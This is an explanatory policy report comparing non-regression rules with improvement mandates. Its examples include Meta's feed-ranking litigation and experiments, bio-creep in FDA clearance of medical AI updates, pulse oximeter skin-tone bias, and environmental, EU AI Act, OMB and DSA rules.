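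In June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed a case by 29 states against Meta to go to trial. The judge found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Meta's platforms are addictive, but did not decide that question. The states' claims of unfair design could cover tools for limiting time, filters that alter people's appearance and Instagram's multiple accounts. They could not cover the ranking itself, because a federal law known as Section 230 protects platforms from many claims over what users post. A Los Angeles jury had already found Meta to blame in a separate case about social media addiction. Meta appealed that verdict in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

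The states' trial began on August 18 and ended in a settlement eight days later. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion but denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement, which needs the court's approval, includes default daily time limits for young users and an overnight block that only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General. The Illinois Attorney General says Meta will also turn off visible like counts and filters that imitate cosmetic surgery for teenagers, and an independent auditor will check for five years whether the measures work. Under these terms, teenagers get by default roughly what Project Daisy would have given them in 2020, and a small fall in time spent is no longer a reason to withhold it.

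Other cases continue. In October 2026, Meta settled with a teenager during a trial over claims that its platforms had harmed her mental health (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

### Experiments with different feeds

Court documents show why companies rejected changes, but experiments are better evidence of what the current ranking does to people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they collected tweets from both versions of 806 users' feeds and asked the users about each tweet. Of the political tweets the ranking chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared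 with 38%.

Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked. The researchers also re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but also showed people less from the other political side, so a feed built on stated preferences could strengthen echo chambers. The study measures what the ranking selects but provides little evidence of its lasting effects, because users rated tweets on one occasion instead of using a different feed over time.

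*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), by Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that did change people's feeds. About 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, and some were randomly given a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. On Facebook, the chronological feed nearly halved the amount of uncivil content people saw. But it showed people more political content on both platforms, and on Facebook it increased the amount of content from untrustworthy sources by about two-thirds.

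Changing the feed had no detectable effect on political polarisation or knowledge over the three months of the experiment. The results do show that the ranking was responsible for some of the incivility on Facebook, but also that it kept some unreliable material away from users. The comparison may make the ranked feed look better than it usually is, however. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that temporarily reduced news from untrustworthy sources.

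People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, roughly 70 times the loss from Project Daisy, so a chronological feed would fail almost any guardrail on time spent. It also increased exposure to unreliable sources, so in this case the guardrail would have blocked a change with serious faults of its own.

A more selective change had a clearer effect on attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that re-ranked people's feeds on X without the company's help. It moved posts expressing any of eight kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude up or down the feed. Their study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025, tested the extension with 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign.

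People who saw fewer of these posts rated their feelings towards the opposing party just over 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale than people whose feeds stayed the same, and people who saw more of them rated theirs colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare the effect to about three years of change in such feelings, but EurekAlert! notes that some questions about it remain open. A 2-point shift after ten days could fade quickly or grow with longer exposure.

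The two results are compatible. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds political and unreliable ones, and the effects may cancel out. The X experiment changed only the hostile posts. A platform that defends its ranking by comparing it with a chronological feed is therefore using an easy comparator, as a hospital would be if it compared new software with no reading at all. The more useful comparison is with a ranking that keeps the benefits of the current one and shows less hostility.

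### Does engagement reflect what people value?

Companies have a reasonable case for watching engagement. People tend to spend time on things they like, and the Twitter users' slight overall preference for ranked tweets supports this. A sudden fall in time spent may mean videos are failing to load or friends' posts have disappeared. If engineers looked only at their target measure, they could launch a change that removed some harmful posts and broke the rest of the app.

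But people also give their attention to things they would rather avoid. The software may show a post to more people because someone commented that they hate it. In a 2020 document quoted by the school districts, Meta's staff reported that teenagers often complained about Instagram's lack of a chronological feed, and that many would change this first. The ranking increased the time they spent, but they said it made posts from close friends harder to find.

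A platform can treat a guardrail breach as a reason to investigate without automatically blocking the launch. When time spent falls, it could check which posts people stopped looking at, ask users whether they miss those posts, and extend the test. Few people answer surveys, and some give the answer that sounds best, but surveys are still useful when behaviour alone is ambiguous. One Meta employee complained that survey results were not given the same weight as behavioural measures such as the number of sessions.

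Competition makes the decision harder. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another, and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. If teenagers move to an app with weaker protections, a safer Instagram may not make them safer. This is a good argument for common rules, such as the EU Digital Services Act's requirement that very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their systems, but a weaker one against a change like Project Daisy, because a 0.29% fall in time spent does not mean that anyone has left for a rival.

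## Repeated updates: how the standard drifts

A launch test limits the damage from one change, but platforms make many changes. Suppose a platform lets each ranking change worsen safety by up to 0.24%, the limit Meta reportedly set for teenagers, and tests each change against the version before it. If the platform launches 100 changes that each use the whole allowance, the harm would grow by 27% (1.0024¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27), even though every change passed.

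Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. It happens when each approval in a series allows a small loss against the previous version. The term comes from drug development, where a drug that has passed a non-inferiority test can become the standard against which the next drug is tested. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Until 2019, the FDA had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, and reviewed each update separately. That year it proposed letting companies update their software by a procedure agreed in advance, but did not specify how that procedure should decide which updates to accept.

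### Three ways to test an update

Feng and colleagues simulated software that decides whether a patient has a disease. They measured its sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it flags) and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged). With a margin of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, an update is acceptable if:

- its sensitivity is no more than 5 points below that of the comparison version,
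- its specificity is no more than 5 points below, and
- at least one of the two is higher than before.

The last condition makes this stricter than an ordinary non-inferiority test, which requires no gain at all. The policies differ in which version they use for the comparison:

- **Original version:** every update has to be acceptable compared with the software that the regulator first approved.
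- **Last approved version:** every update has to be acceptable compared with the one now in use.
- **Every approved version:** an update has to be acceptable compared with all of them, and the policy also limits the total number of mistaken approvals.

Every additional test gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck, so the third policy limits mistakes with an error budget. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals could not exceed 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each proposal uses part of the budget, which the company gets back when that proposal's tests drop out of the window. If the company spread the budget evenly, each update would have to pass at a significance level of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under the other two policies.

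### How 20 acceptable updates add up

In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. If the software starts at 80% on both, the true figures are:

| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable against the last version? | Acceptable against the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | – | – |
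| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 76.25% | 80% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% | Yes | No |
| 20 | 67.5% | 67.5% | Yes | No |

Each pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 updates lower them by 12.5 points. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the software would then miss 325 instead of 200. Comparing each update with the original version would have stopped the decline at the second update, which is within the margin but worse than the original on both measures.

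A company might cause this unintentionally, by dropping inputs to make the software cheaper or easier to explain, or by repeatedly fitting its models too closely to the training data. Feng and colleagues add that companies have sometimes changed products mainly for financial reasons, for example to make it harder for competitors to compare against them.

In the simulation, the software's true performance was unknown, so data also had to show each update's small gain. Over 200 rounds, the policy that used the last approved version accepted about nine updates on average, which was enough to lower sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5%.

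### The opposite fault

Comparing every update with the original software prevents this slow decline but does not protect later improvements. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The original software had a sensitivity of about 70%. Once updates had raised it to 80%, the policy would still approve a version at 75% because it was better than the original. The policy approved 42 updates on average, and over the whole period it performed hardly better than accepting every proposal without a test.

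The policy that used the last approved version did well here. A proposal that was worse on both measures could not show the required gain, so the software mostly kept the improvements it had made. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end of each simulation:

| Policy | Gradual decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
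| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Only the last policy did well in both, but its caution can lower average sensitivity. When the company proposed a large improvement in every round, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the period under this policy and 77.1% under the policy that compared each update with the last approved version. In another simulation, the company retrained its model on increasing amounts of data, which usually improved it. Approving every update immediately gave an average sensitivity of 92.2%, while the three testing policies averaged between 82.5% and 84.5% because each improvement had to be proven before it reached patients.

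The error budget also fails if the ranking of the versions keeps changing. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times, as might happen if the mix of patients varied. The policy accepted some of them, and sensitivity ended at 63.3%, versus 77.3% for the original software. They recommend checking that the ranking is fairly stable before using the method. They also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between, because no automatic policy they studied could limit errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates.

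These are simulations with 50 runs each, and Feng and colleagues designed the first to cause bio-creep. The simulations show what each policy permits, but not how often companies propose updates like these.

An overall measure can also hide a decline in one group. If a minority makes up 10% of patients with the disease, a loss of 1 point in overall sensitivity could be a loss of 10 points for the minority and none for anyone else. Five such updates could lower sensitivity for the minority by 50 points. Feng and colleagues note that a regulator can treat accuracy in each subgroup as a separate measure, which would catch this decline if the group had enough patients.

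### Chains of predicates

American device clearance also works by repeated comparison, because a device that the FDA clears as equivalent to an already marketed device, called a predicate, can become a predicate itself. According to Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98% of reviewed devices reach the market by this route, known as 510(k).

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* traces the predicates of the AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of the 168 devices, 159 came through the 510(k) route, and 155 of these had an identifiable main predicate. The predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain of 20 devices would take 44 years, but a company that updates its software every month reaches 20 versions in under two years.

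The 155 devices relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which were not AI devices. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) similarly found that more than a third of the devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had a direct predicate without AI. It also found that the software's task often changed along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology, and called this a safety concern. For example, the predicate for the knee software KOALA tracked vertebrae. When the task changes, no single accuracy figure can be compared along the chain, so nobody can tell whether accuracy fell.

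A manufacturer chooses its own predicate, so the 510(k) route can have the faults of both simple policies. Citing a recent device may allow a small loss on top of earlier ones, while citing an old device may avoid comparison with better products that came later. Most companies choose recent predicates, but the oldest in the 2024 group dated from 2006. These studies of predicate chains show that the conditions for bio-creep exist, but they did not measure whether accuracy declined.

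### What recalls can show

Recalls are one possible sign of problems with a device. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, after a median of about 15 months. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one.

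That difference shrinks after adjustment for other features of the devices, so the argument for requiring such studies is weaker than it first looks. In Ren and colleagues' model, a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap heavily. Hardware mattered more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

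Recalls are also a poor way to detect drift. They usually follow a fault that somebody notices, such as a wrong result or a program that stops working. A hospital is unlikely to notice that its software catches 77 strokes in 100 when an older version caught 80. It is even less likely to report a weakness that every product on the market shares. The low recall rate is some reassurance about sudden failures, but it is little evidence against bio-creep.

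### Predetermined change control plans

In December 2022 Congress gave companies a way to update devices without a new application each time. A company submits a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. The company can then make those changes on its own. A change that does not fit the plan may still need a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

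The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned changes,
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA's 2024 version of this guidance states that the methods should keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations", which gives reviewers a reason to ask about results for different patient groups. But the guidance is not binding, so a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

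The law, as published by GovInfo, allows the FDA to clear a plan for a 510(k) device only if the device would "remain substantially equivalent to the predicate" after the changes. This is close to Feng and colleagues' policy of testing against the original. It prevents repeated updates from gradually lowering the standard, because the predicate stays the same, but it does not by itself protect improvements. If software enters the market with a sensitivity of 80% and updates raise it to 90%, a later update that lowers it to 82% could still leave it equivalent to the predicate.

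Congress also specified that other manufacturers may use as a predicate only the version the FDA reviewed, not versions changed under a plan. Competitors therefore can't use a version that got worse under its plan as their standard, but they also don't have to match one that improved. A rival at 80% can still compare itself with the reviewed version at 80%, even if that software has since improved.

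The FDA could deal with part of this without a new law, because the statute already allows it to require performance standards for changes made under a plan. It could ask a company to test each update against both the predicate and the best version so far. For now, few devices have plans, which appeared in the public summaries of only 28 of the 168 AI devices newly authorised in 2024.

The FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalizing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August 2026, the agency also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale (FDA, 2026).

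### Pulse oximeters: a fault that persists without any decline

Successive devices can preserve a harm even if none is worse than the one before. The clearest example is the pulse oximeter, which uses light to estimate how much oxygen is in the blood. Skin pigment can make the reading less accurate, and dangerously low oxygen is more likely to go unnoticed in patients with darker skin. Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, as Lipnick and colleagues point out in an article summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

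Suppose an oximeter is accurate on light skin but reads 3 points too high on dark skin. A patient with dark skin whose oxygen saturation is 88% gets a reading of 91% and may look well enough to go without treatment. A new oximeter with the same errors is equivalent to the old one. If ten successive models share the error, comparing the tenth with any or all of the first nine won't reveal it. To find it, the manufacturer has to compare readings with blood samples and report the results separately by skin tone.

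The FDA's 2013 guidance made such an error hard to detect. The guidance recommended testing an oximeter on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. In the example, the average error across ten people, two of them with dark skin, would be only 0.6 points. Two people are also too few to show reliably how the device performs on dark skin.

Many manufacturers did not report even that much. Sleep Review describes a study led by researchers at Johns Hopkins, who searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have tested a diverse group without mentioning it, but doctors could not tell from the summaries.

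In January 2025 the FDA proposed replacing the 2013 guidance. The draft recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. At least 38 people would therefore be in the darkest group, making the estimate for that group about four times as precise as one based on two people. Testers would judge skin tone by eye, on a ten-shade scale, and with an instrument.

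The draft also covers oximeters already on sale. Undark (2025) reports that the FDA expects some to meet the new criteria without major changes. Their manufacturers could submit test results, which the agency intends to review within 30 days, and label the devices as accurate across skin tones. The FDA also proposed publishing a list of these devices so that hospitals could choose between them and other oximeters.

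Nearly two years later, the guidance is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the lower-priority list, and in October 2026 the FDA again made it a second-tier priority. Taylor explains that the agency will publish documents on that list if resources permit. Until the FDA publishes the final guidance, the existing recommendation of 10 participants remains in place.

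Some manufacturers have sought better accuracy across skin tones anyway. In July 2026 Philips received 510(k) clearance for a sensor that it says is accurate to 1.6% across diverse skin tones, as Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. Medtronic has also announced clearance of a processor designed to be more consistent across skin tones. The equivalence route therefore allows better oximeters, but it also lets manufacturers keep selling the old kind. An overall accuracy figure can also hide larger errors for people with dark skin. If they provide a quarter of the test readings, typical errors of 2.5 percentage points for them and 1.2 for everyone else combine to give about 1.6.

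### The case for equivalence review

Shapiro defends substantial equivalence as the right approach for most devices. A good argument for it is that most new devices resemble older ones. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that reviewers can use the predicate to identify a device's class, the special requirements that apply and the existing evidence of safety. They can then concentrate on what is new.

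This saves time. In 2024, the median review of an AI device took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 days under De Novo, the route for devices with no suitable predicate. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because new kinds of device would take longer to review under any system. Still, delay can harm patients. If new software would help hospitals find ten more strokes a month, an extra seven months of review would mean 70 missed strokes.

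A shorter review also costs manufacturers less, which helps small companies compete and can lower prices. A clinic that can't afford the best product may still be able to buy one equivalent to last year's. Even a flawed pulse oximeter gives a quick estimate of oxygen without a blood sample, and the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* describes the devices as useful despite their limitations. If the FDA had refused to clear any oximeter until it worked equally well on all skin tones, many patients would have had no continuous monitoring, including patients with dark skin.

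The FDA has resisted pressure to make review even lighter. In 2026 it rejected a petition to waive parts of the 510(k) process for some radiology software that helps detect disease, according to RAPS.

These benefits come mostly from not having to prove everything again for each device, so a regulator can raise the standard and still keep most of them. The FDA could keep the 510(k) route for oximeters and require results by skin tone from every new one. Testing 150 people costs more than testing ten, and Lipnick and colleagues warn that the draft could cause unintended harm unless the FDA refines it. But manufacturers would pay for the larger test once per device, while the present standard harms patients with darker skin every time an oximeter misses low oxygen.

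## Non-regression rules and improvement mandates compared

Most of the "no worse than current practice" rules used by device regulators, banks and social media companies are non-regression rules, which forbid falling below an existing level of performance or protection. An improvement mandate requires an organisation to reduce a harm, or to look for better alternatives and adopt them. A regulator that wants better pulse oximeters has to require more than non-regression, because a new model can meet a non-regression rule by performing as well as last year's.

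### How the two kinds of rule work

Suppose a hospital uses software that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software catches 80 of every 100 cases in white patients and 70 of every 100 in Black patients. Under a non-regression rule, the hospital may keep this software indefinitely or replace it with any software that does at least as well for both groups.

An improvement mandate could require a specific result, such as catching 78 of every 100 cases in every group by 2029. It could instead require "reasonable efforts" to reduce missed cases, or require the hospital to search for better software and adopt it under certain conditions. A hospital that tries hard but misses the target violates the first kind of mandate but not the second.

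| | Non-regression rule | Improvement mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that may persist | All the harm the current system does | Harm that remains after the target or the required effort |
| Who has to prove something | Whoever proposes a change | Whoever runs the current system |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | The current system stays | The owner may have to collect data, make changes or stop |
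| More likely mistake | Refusing a better system | Adopting a worse one |
| Incentive to replace an old system | None | Strong, if the mandate covers systems already in use |
| Enforcement | Compare two sets of results | Judge what was feasible and how much effort was enough |

Whether wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting software does more harm depends partly on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose the hospital adopts new software that misses 12 more cases a year than the old. If monitoring exposes the problem after six months, the hospital misses six extra cases, but if it takes three years to notice, it misses 36. Now suppose the hospital wrongly rejects software that would have caught five more cases a year, and keeps its old software for another six years. It then misses 30 extra cases. A strict non-regression rule therefore makes most sense where failures are hard to detect or reverse,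 while a regulator can more safely push for change where monitoring is good.

Non-regression rules are easier to enforce than improvement mandates, as long as somebody recorded the old results, because an improvement mandate requires an inspector to judge alternatives that the organisation never tried. Environmental regulators have used both kinds of rule for decades, and their experience provides some evidence of how each works in practice.

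### Anti-backsliding in the Clean Water Act

In the United States, factories and sewage works need a permit to discharge waste into rivers and lakes, and each permit lasts at most five years. Since 1987 the Clean Water Act has generally forbidden regulators to loosen a permit's limits when they renew it, a rule known as anti-backsliding. They may make exceptions, for example when a plant has changed substantially or new information shows the old limit was wrong. Even then, the new limit must meet the national minimum and protect water quality.

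The rule protects the limit in the permit, not the factory's actual performance. Suppose a permit allows 30 milligrams of a pollutant per litre, and new equipment brings a factory's discharge down to 12. The factory may go back to 30 unless the regulator tightens the permit. The FDA's update plans for medical software have a similar gap, because they protect equivalence to the original predicate but don't protect later improvements.

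Tighter limits come from a different part of the Clean Water Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for each industry, based on what good technology can achieve at a cost the industry can afford. It must review these limits regularly but does not have to revise them each time. The EPA set limits for steam power plants in 1982 and did not substantially revise them until 2015. During those 33 years, the anti-backsliding rule could keep a plant's permit from getting weaker, but it could not make the plant adopt better wastewater treatment.

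The economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro estimated that the share of American waters safe for fishing rose by about 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. The anti-backsliding rule cannot explain all of this improvement, since it began halfway through that period and operated alongside national limits and large federal grants for sewage works.

### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

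Grandfathering means exempting systems already in use from requirements placed on new ones. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict national standards for new power plants, but mostly left existing ones to the states. An old plant had to meet those standards only if its owner modified it in a way that increased pollution. Congress expected the old plants to wear out and close.

Many stayed open. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at fossil-fuel generating units that had started operating by 1978. In 2010 they produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. Per unit of electricity, they emitted more than three and a half times as much as newer units:

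(75 ÷ 45) ÷ (25 ÷ 55) ≈ 3.7

Some of these plants would have stayed open under any law, so their continued operation doesn't show that the exemption delayed their closure. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue tested this in 1993 with data on 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by roughly three years, but they found no statistically significant effect on emissions from that ageing. The evidence that grandfathering delays replacement is stronger than the evidence that the delay itself caused much pollution in that period. The larger and more obvious harm is that the exemption let plants pollute more for as long as they ran.

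The modification trigger also gave owners a reason to avoid upgrades or to describe them as routine maintenance, and from 1999 the government sued several utilities for the latter. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found some evidence that plants at greater risk of enforcement spent less on capital projects, but no detectable change in their fuel efficiency or emissions.

Congress eventually covered old plants in another way, with a 1990 law that limited total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and required old plants to hold a tradable allowance for every ton they emitted. These emissions fell by more than 90% over the next three decades, although cheap natural gas and other regulations also contributed.

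### Japan's Top Runner standards

Japan has used an improvement mandate for household appliances and cars since 1999. Under the Top Runner programme, the government identifies the most energy-efficient product on the market in each category. It then sets a standard near that level, sometimes higher if it expects the technology to improve, and gives manufacturers several years to meet it. If the best refrigerator of a certain size uses 300 kilowatt-hours a year and most others use 450, manufacturers might have five years to get down to 300.

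Each manufacturer has to meet the standard on average, weighted by sales, so it can keep selling a less efficient model if its other models make up the difference. The government can name companies that fall short, order them to improve and eventually fine them, although the fines are small.

By the government's figures, refrigerators became 55% more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with an expected 31%. Air conditioners improved by 68% between 1997 and 2004, compared with an expected 66%. These results show that the targets were achievable, but not how much the programme contributed, because appliances were improving anyway. Manufacturers also help set the targets and may argue for easy ones. The choice of measure also mattered. Japan changed its refrigerator test in 2006 because the old one greatly underestimated how much electricity refrigerators used in people's homes.

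A similar standard for sepsis software would start from the product that catches the most cases in its worst-served group, and every vendor would have to match it by a certain date. The regulator would know the target is feasible because a product on the market already meets it. But this works only if the products differ. If every oximeter on the market reads too high on dark skin, the best of them will still be a poor standard.

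### The EU AI Act and systems already in use

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI used for hiring, credit scoring and many medical purposes as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. These are improvement mandates, so a developer cannot satisfy them merely by showing that its software is no more biased than the recruiters it replaces.

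But many systems will never have to meet these requirements, because the original Act exempted most high-risk systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026, unless their design or purpose changed significantly. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high level overviews* calls this a regulatory loophole. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The later dates postpone the requirements and let more systems qualify for the exemption.

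The exemption covers a type and model of software, not just the copies already sold. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can sell the same program to hundreds of other employers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change, but systems for private employers and banks have no such deadline.

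While the change was under negotiation, Soares (2026) reported critics' objections in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that hiring software might stay outside it "indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said the timetable gave companies an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early, since those face the most obligations.

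The design-change trigger resembles the one for American power plants. Suppose a vendor learns that its exempt hiring program wrongly rejects older applicants. If fixing this requires a significant redesign, the vendor must bring the whole program into compliance, but it has no such duty under the Act if it leaves the fault alone. Software changes more often than power plants do, so many vendors may lose the exemption within a few years. But a vendor can keep selling an old version to customers who don't want to change. Exempt programs must still comply with other laws, including the EU's rules on discrimination and data protection.

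The EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national enforcement bodies were late, which would have made compliance more expensive. EU banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postpones the problem. If that is right, the EU should have simplified the duties for every system instead of exempting those that reach the market first.

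The amendment also contains a non-regression rule for the law itself. The European Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where other product laws give equivalent protection, but only if this does not reduce the overall level of protection. Another new provision lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. This removes a legal obstacle to improvement, but the provision "does not create any obligation" to do this work.

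The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, so they have not been enforced. Its bans on certain uses of AI, most of which took effect in February 2025, cover both old and new systems.

### How US agencies compare AI with existing processes

American federal agencies follow instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered AI that affects people's rights or safety, and OMB replaced it in April 2025 with a memorandum on "high-impact" AI. The two differ in what they ask agencies to compare and correct:

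| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "Alternative strategies", if the benefit cannot be expressed in numbers | "Existing agency processes" |
| Disparities between groups | Test for them, and reduce those that "lead to, or perpetuate" unlawful discrimination or harmful bias | Describe plans to reduce expected harms such as unlawful discrimination, and monitor for possible breaches of civil rights law |
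| When to stop using the AI | If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, among other reasons | If the agency does not follow the minimum practices |
| Systems already in use | Covered from December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | Covered from April 2026 |
| Pilot projects | Covered if used in real conditions | Exempt if small and short |

The word "perpetuate" in the 2024 version extended its requirements to existing harms. If a benefits office had always wrongly refused disabled applicants more often than others, and new software did the same, the office could not defend the software by saying that nothing had changed. It had to reduce the disparity or stop using the software. The later version still requires agencies to obey civil rights law, but it drops this separate duty, which also covered harmful bias that might be legal.

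The baseline also changed from "alternative strategies", which could include a better-designed form, more staff or different software, to "existing agency processes", which means the status quo. The difference is limited because the 2024 comparison was compulsory only where an agency could not measure the benefit. Neither memorandum makes the comparison a pass-or-fail test. The 2025 version also calls for agencies to document the effects of not using AI, which could expose harm in current practice if officials take the task seriously.

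The 2024 memorandum also accounted for human bias. Agencies normally had to let people choose a human decision instead of an AI one, but could skip this if they showed that the human alternative would be less fair.

Unlike the EU, OMB did not exempt older systems in either version. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would increase overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work. Before the 2024 version was final, the civil rights group Upturn (2023) warned that broad waivers could leave the rule with little effect.

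Agencies can also avoid the requirements by classifying a system as low-impact. OMB presumes that AI used to screen applicants for federal jobs is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 OPM, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside this category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). Software that only advises can still change decisions, as Albright found with bail recommendations. If an agency classifies such a tool as mere support, nobody has to test it under the memorandum.

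The first memorandum had little time to produce results because it was in force for only four months after its main deadline. The clearest evidence on the second comes from auditors. OMB told large agencies to set up AI governance boards within 90 days of April 2025. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency needed such a board and better classification of high-impact uses. An agency that hasn't worked out which of its systems are high-impact is unlikely to have tested them properly.

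### Hospitals' duty under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to patient care decision support tools, from AI to simple scoring charts. Since May 2025, hospitals and other providers have had to make "reasonable efforts" to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

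The rule covers tools already in use, and a hospital cannot excuse a discriminatory tool because it has used it for years. The rule would have applied to the old kidney equation, which raised the estimate for Black patients. But the duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, so a program that predicts cost and leaves out all six characteristics would not trigger it, even if the program ranked sick Black patients too low. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, though someone would first have to notice the problem.

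When the Department of Health and Human Services judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider the hospital's size and resources, what the developer told it about possible bias, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. This flexibility is fair to a small rural hospital, but it makes the minimum requirement hard to state in advance. No penalty under this part of the rule is publicly known. The department often settles discrimination complaints by agreement, so the absence of penalties does not prove that hospitals have done nothing, but it does leave them few decided cases to learn from.

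### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks of their services every year, including risks from recommender systems. Platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps to reduce the risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

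A platform cannot meet this duty by showing that its new ranking is no worse than the last one. It can argue that a change would be disproportionate, but a small drop in the time users spend on the platform would be a weak argument against a change that clearly reduced harm to children. But the law doesn't specify how far a risk must fall, so a platform and the Commission can disagree for years about whether the platform has done enough.

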